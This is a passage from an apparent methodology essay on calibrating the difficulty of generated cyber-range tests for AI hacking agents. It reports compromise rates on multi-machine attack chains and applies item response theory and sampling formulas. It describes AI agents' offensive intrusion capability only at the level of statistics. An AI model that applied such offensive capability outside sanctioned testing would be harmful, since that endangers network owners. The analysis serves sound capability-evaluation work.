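Chain length had a larger effect than network size. Kimi-K3 compromised the first machine in 73.8% of runs, the first two in 64.2% and all three in 55.7%. GPT-5.6-Luna compromised the first machine in 44.3% of runs and all three in 23.5%. If a generator produced chains of one to three machines, the same model's success rate would differ by about 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest chains.

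Success fell more slowly than it would have if each machine were an independent obstacle as hard as the first, in which case Kimi-K3 would have finished 40% of chains and GPT-5.6-Luna 9%. This may be because models that got past the first machine tended to be on chains that suited them, or because the later flaws were easier. Jiang and colleagues note that agents would have to start from a ready-made foothold to separate the difficulty of the later flaws from that of sustaining a long attack.

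Success depended most on what the agent knew at the start. Given only an entry address and an objective, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of attacks. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and the names of the services and vulnerabilities, together with the credentials, raised it to 55.7%. The corresponding rates for GPT-5.6-Luna were 4.5%, 6.6% and 23.5%. Jiang and colleagues point out that the names may help partly because models already know these public vulnerabilities. A generator could accidentally cause a similar difference if, for instance, the joinery firm's booking application displayed its version number on some instances but not others.

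### Extra steps in VAST

Wan also held the vulnerability fixed but changed the work an agent had to do before reaching it. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved seven of nine tasks in their basic form and none when the full business workflow came first. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.016), although nine pairs from one model are a small sample. More time may not help, since two other models had up to 500 turns on the harder versions and each solved only one of the nine.

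A smaller experiment added the requirements gradually to four tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved three in their basic form, three when requests also needed an extra header, and none when the agent also had to create a matching business record. GLM-5.3 solved four, four and one. These drops are not significant with four tasks, but they suggest that the number of steps predicts difficulty poorly, because adding the header left both models' solve counts unchanged while adding the business record eliminated most of their solves.

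Extra requirements did not always make tasks harder either. Wan tested three models on six systems with other workflows, giving each model 18 basic instances and 18 matching instances with extra requirements. GLM-5.3 solved 13 of the basic instances and 12 of those with extra requirements, Grok 4.7 solved 15 and 11, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 10 and 13.

Withholding a piece of information had the clearest effect on difficulty. In the system described earlier with the hidden module name, solves rose from 0 of 18 to 18 of 18 once the models could read the list of modules, and they needed only four to six of their 40 turns. A generator that varied whether such a list was visible would mix nearly impossible instances with easy ones.

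### Radicals and incidentals

Designers of school and university exams have a similar problem when software writes their questions. Gierl and Lai (2025), in *Automated Item Generation*, compare the template for a question, called an item model, to a mould from which a program can make hundreds or thousands of questions. Exam designers need to know which parts of the template they can change without making some students' questions harder than others'.

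Radicals are the features that drive difficulty, and incidentals are the features that are supposed not to affect it. Gierl, Zhou and Alves explain in *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* that changing only the incidentals produces isomorphs, which should be equally hard. Changing one or more radicals produces variants, which test the material at different levels of difficulty.

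On the joinery firm's network, hostnames and passwords are meant to be incidentals. Chain length, the choice of vulnerability and the available information are probably radicals. Surface variation therefore usually changes incidentals, while structural variation usually changes radicals too. This is why it is hard to make instances both novel and equally difficult. Ideally, an evaluator would replace one vulnerability with another that requires different steps but is equally hard.

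A feature that designers treat as incidental can still affect difficulty. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (2026) defines incidentals as characteristics that designers assume have no influence on difficulty. *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis* (2026) notes that the story around a question may change how people process it. The code inserted in Evolve-CTF left the attack unchanged but affected difficulty, as a radical would. The key of 0 in picoCTF also affected difficulty.

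Evidence from classrooms is fairly reassuring. In *Effect of discrete and continuous parameter variation on difficulty*, Chen, Zilles and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 300 question generators from four university STEM courses. For most generators, the choice of parameters had no significant effect on difficulty, but for some it did. Students answering coursework questions may also react differently from agents exploring a network.

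Test designers can also use radicals to predict difficulty. *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* (2023) describes an experiment in which 307 people from three countries solved 23 generated pattern puzzles. The number and type of rules in a puzzle partly predicted how hard it was.

### Formulas for difficulty

Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items together. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, an agent with ability *θ* solves an instance of difficulty *b* with probability

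1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* − *b*)))

If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 0.50. If ability is one unit higher, the probability is 0.73. Ability and difficulty are measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

The linear logistic test model adds an account of where difficulty comes from. It treats each instance's difficulty as a sum of contributions from its radicals:

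*b* = *c* + *q*₁*η*₁ + *q*₂*η*₂ + …

Here *c* is a baseline, *q*₁ is the amount of the first radical in the instance, and *η*₁ is the difficulty each unit adds. The researcher supplies the *q* values and estimates the *η* values from results.

RangeFactory's size experiment fits this form reasonably well. Increasing the number of machines from 7 to 50 lowered the log-odds of success by 0.43 for Kimi-K3, 0.42 for GLM-5.2, 0.45 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 0.54 for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a single weight of about 0.45 roughly describes the effect on all four models. A fixed drop of ten percentage points would be impossible for a model that started with a success rate of 5%. The conversion to log-odds is only approximate, because each rate is an average over chains of different difficulty.

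The model could greatly reduce the work needed to calibrate a generator. The earlier generator, with three slots and 20 modules per slot, has 8,000 routes, too many to test one by one. If the modules' contributions add up, 58 numbers describe the difficulty of every route: one baseline and 19 differences for each slot.

The difficulties of individual vulnerabilities may not simply add up in a real attack. Two moderately hard vulnerabilities make an impossible chain if they are incompatible. An agent also has to complete every step, so an easy second step cannot make up for an impossible first one, whereas in a sum it could. Fitting the model to each step separately, using the intermediate objectives that RangeFactory records, would avoid the second problem.

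An item-family model allows for differences that the radicals do not explain. Instead of giving all instances of a template the same difficulty, it assumes that their difficulties follow a normal distribution:

*b* ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*²)

Each template has an average difficulty *μ*, which can come from the sum of radicals. The standard deviation *σ* measures how far individual instances typically lie from that average. If the evaluator has changed only true incidentals, *σ* should be close to zero. Two templates can have the same *μ* but very different *σ*, and a single instance then represents the template with the smaller *σ* much better.

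### Item response theory on AI benchmarks

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) fits such models to responses from up to 192 language models to 5,067 items on eight safety benchmarks. It estimates each item's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply success rises with ability. Few security tests have results from close to that many models.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) applies the Rasch model to agents, treating each combination of a language model and its supporting software as a separate agent. Given a random successful run and a random failed one, the fitted model assigned the successful run a higher probability of success about 94% of the time. This figure covers runs the researchers had already observed, so it does not measure how well the fitted model predicts results on new instances.

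The same paper points out that a task's estimated difficulty may reflect its feasibility, the strictness of its scoring and the agents' familiarity with it. Familiarity is a serious problem because a vulnerability will look easy if the reference agents have memorized its write-up. An evaluator who balances instances using these estimates would build the contamination into the test and might no longer detect it.

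*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) argues against measuring an item's difficulty by its average failure rate, because this ignores how capable the failing models were. An instance that only weak agents have tried will look harder than it is. The paper recommends estimating difficulty with models of widely different ability.

Instances from one template also strain item response theory's assumption that results on different items are unrelated once ability and difficulty are taken into account. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends the theory for AI benchmarks but acknowledges that this assumption is more problematic for some of them. An agent that has learned where the joinery template keeps its backup password will do better on every instance. Treating 100 such instances as independent items would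 overstate the precision of the agent's estimated ability.

*Position* (2025) argues that AI evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, and stresses that an ability estimate *θ* has meaning only within the chosen statistical model. Evaluators should therefore report the plain success rate beside it.

### Twenty runs of one template

Suppose that a model's success probability averages 0.50 across the joinery template's instances, with a standard deviation of 0.15, so most instances fall between 0.35 and 0.65. The evaluator wants to estimate the average from at most 20 runs. These numbers are invented because no study appears to have measured the spread for a generated network.

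She could run one random instance 20 times or 20 random instances once each. The error of her estimate has two sources, the choice of instances and the luck of each run. The variance between instances is 0.15², or 0.0225. For an instance with success probability *p*, the variance of a single run is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of this over all instances is

0.50 × 0.50 − 0.0225 = 0.2275

Repeating one instance averages out the luck of the runs but not the choice of instance. The variance of the score is

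0.0225 + 0.2275 / 20 = 0.0339

and its square root, the standard error, is about 0.18. With 20 different instances, both sources average out:

(0.0225 + 0.2275) / 20 = 0.0125

This gives a standard error of about 0.11. For *m* instances with *n* runs each, an average success probability *μ* and a standard deviation *τ* between instances, the general formula for the variance is

*τ*² / *m* + (*μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*²) / (*mn*)

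Twenty runs on one instance therefore give about as much precision as seven runs on seven different instances. More repeats do not solve the problem, because the standard error after 200 runs on one instance would still be 0.15, compared with 0.04 for 200 instances run once each.

With one run per instance, the standard error would be 0.11 even if all instances were equally hard, because the total variance of a run is 0.25 either way. Instance variance becomes a problem when an evaluator repeats a few instances and treats every run as independent, because she would then report a standard error of 0.11 when the true figure was 0.18.

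If each instance is run only once, the results cannot separate hard instances from unlucky runs. In tests of the six additional systems, for example, Wan ran each of 42 combinations of model, system and difficulty level once on each of three seeds. In 13 of the 42, the model succeeded on some seeds and failed on others. Some seeds may have been harder, or the model may have been inconsistent.

### The same seeds for every model

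When an evaluator compares two models, an easy set of instances matters less if both models receive it. How much less depends on whether they find the same instances hard. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their success probabilities across instances. If both models have the average and spread in the example, the variance of the difference between their scores is

2*τ*²(1 − *ρ*) / *m* + 2(*μ*(1 − *μ*) − *τ*²) / (*mn*)

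If the models receive different random seeds, *ρ* is zero. The table gives the standard error of the difference.

| Runs for each model | Different seeds | Same seeds, *ρ* = 0.5 | Same seeds, *ρ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instance, 20 runs | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 20 instances, 1 run each | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 20 instances, 10 runs each | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

Sharing seeds helps most when there are few instances and many repeats. With 20 instances run once each, it barely matters, because most of the variation comes from chance in individual runs. It still prevents one model from drawing harder instances than the other, and it requires no extra runs when both models are available. Even with shared seeds, 20 runs per model are too few for most purposes, since a standard error of 0.15 means a gap of 29 percentage points could be due to chance.

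Comparisons on shared seeds can mislead when particular instances are unusually hard for one model. Across Wan's six additional systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 29 of 42 instances and GLM-5.3 solved 28. But on one system, whose flaw was in how a web gateway checked addresses, DeepSeek solved one of six and GLM solved five. On the two business workflows, DeepSeek solved 16 of 18 and GLM solved 11. An evaluator who tested both models on only the gateway, or only the workflows, would have found a clear winner, although the models were about equal overall. Exam designers look for a similar problem, called differential item functioning, in which equally able people from different groups have unequal chances of answering the same question correctly.

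In the experiment where Wan explained VAST's shared workflow in the prompt, Grok 4.7 ended 7 of its 30 runs without sending a request, including all three runs on one topic. The other two models never did this. The cause may have little to do with hacking skill. An evaluator should report such runs separately, because making the instance technically easier might not change the result.

When some instances are harder for one model than for another, the remedy is to test on more kinds of instance. Repeating the same shared seeds only measures the models' difference on those seeds more precisely.

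### Ways to even out difficulty

The simplest measure is to fix the radicals (the features that affect difficulty) that are easy to count. Every RangeFactory chain has three machines in a line, and an evaluator could also fix the network's size and what the agent knows at the start. These features are set directly, so they need no calibration on a model. But fixing them excludes shorter, longer and branching attacks, and an agent that has learned the common outline can use it every time. Chains of equal length may also differ in difficulty, as the effect of a single added requirement in VAST suggests.

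Stratified sampling keeps more variety. The evaluator divides the possible instances into groups, such as small and large networks, and draws a fixed number from each group for every model. Suppose half of the joinery template's instances have a success probability of 0.65 and the other half 0.35, which gives the same average and spread as before. If she runs two random instances ten times each, the standard error is 0.15. If she picks one from each group instead, it is 0.11. With 20 instances run once each, stratifying lowers the standard error only from 0.112 to 0.107.

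Stratification keeps every kind of instance, but the evaluator has to know which features to group by. It also remains fair when a new model has different strengths, because every model still gets the same mixture. If the groups no longer reflect which instances are hard for that model, the evaluator loses some precision.

Calibration with reference agents aims to match difficulty more closely. The evaluator runs several agents on each instance to estimate its difficulty, then keeps only the instances within a narrow range. Estimating one agent's success probability on one instance with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 runs. At Kimi-K3's median of 45 minutes per run on RangeFactory's networks, that is about 75 hours per instance.

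Calibrating modules takes less work, because many instances share each module. Suppose that the modules' contributions to difficulty add up, that the difficulties of the 8,000 routes follow a normal distribution, and that the success probabilities again have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the evaluator kept only routes within half a standard deviation of average difficulty, she would lose the easiest and hardest ones, but about 3,000 would remain, and the standard deviation of their success probabilities would fall to about 0.04.

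The results in RangeFactory and VAST differ on whether such a calibration carries over to the next model. The effect of network size was similar for four models, so an estimate from three of them would have worked tolerably for the fourth. But a calibration of Wan's gateway system on GLM-5.3 would have been badly wrong for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Evaluators should therefore use several different reference agents and check the estimates for each new model.

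A reference agent can also link tests from different years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a related idea to place models and whole benchmarks on one scale, though it acknowledges that a single number cannot fully capture a model's capabilities. Suppose an open model, saved with its software, scores 0.50 on last year's instances and 0.44 on this year's. The new set is then harder by 0.24 in log-odds, so a new model that scores 0.60 on it would be expected to score about 0.66 on the old one. The saved model cannot learn from later write-ups, so any change in its score comes from the instances or from chance. The adjustment assumes that the new set is harder by the same amount for both models.

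People can serve as the reference instead, but someone who has solved one instance knows the template, so each new measurement needs new people. A large competition can supply them. In picoCTF, about 32 teams received each instance of a generated challenge. *BRIDGE* (2026), conversely, predicts how long people need for a task from how well models perform on it. Human calibration does not limit the range of instances, but it measures difficulty for people, and an agent may be slowed by other things, such as a large volume of text.

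An evaluator who rejects outliers after only a few runs per instance will mostly reject instances whose scores were extreme by chance. With five runs per instance in the example above, only about a third of the variance in the observed scores comes from real differences in difficulty. An instance of exactly average difficulty has a one in 16 chance that all five runs succeed or all five fail. Rejecting every instance that the reference agent fails has the same bias against hard instances as validation by a single model, and using another model might lead to different rejections. It is safer to reject an instance only for an identifiable fault, such as picoCTF's key of 0.

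Reporting the spread in difficulty does not reduce the variety of instances. The evaluator publishes the number of templates, instances and runs, and estimates the spread for each model. This estimate requires many instances, each run more than once. In the example, with five runs per instance, the variance of instance scores would be 0.050 if all instances were equally hard and 0.068 with the assumed spread. Twenty instances are too few to detect that difference reliably, but 100 would probably be enough.

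The spread in success rates also depends on the model's ability, so the evaluator has to estimate it again for each model. If one model succeeds at rates of 0.65 and 0.35 on two instances, the Rasch model predicts rates of about 0.97 and 0.92 for a model three units higher in ability. The standard deviation would fall from 0.15 to 0.03 although the instances had not changed. A small spread for a strong model is therefore no evidence that the generator produces equally difficult instances.
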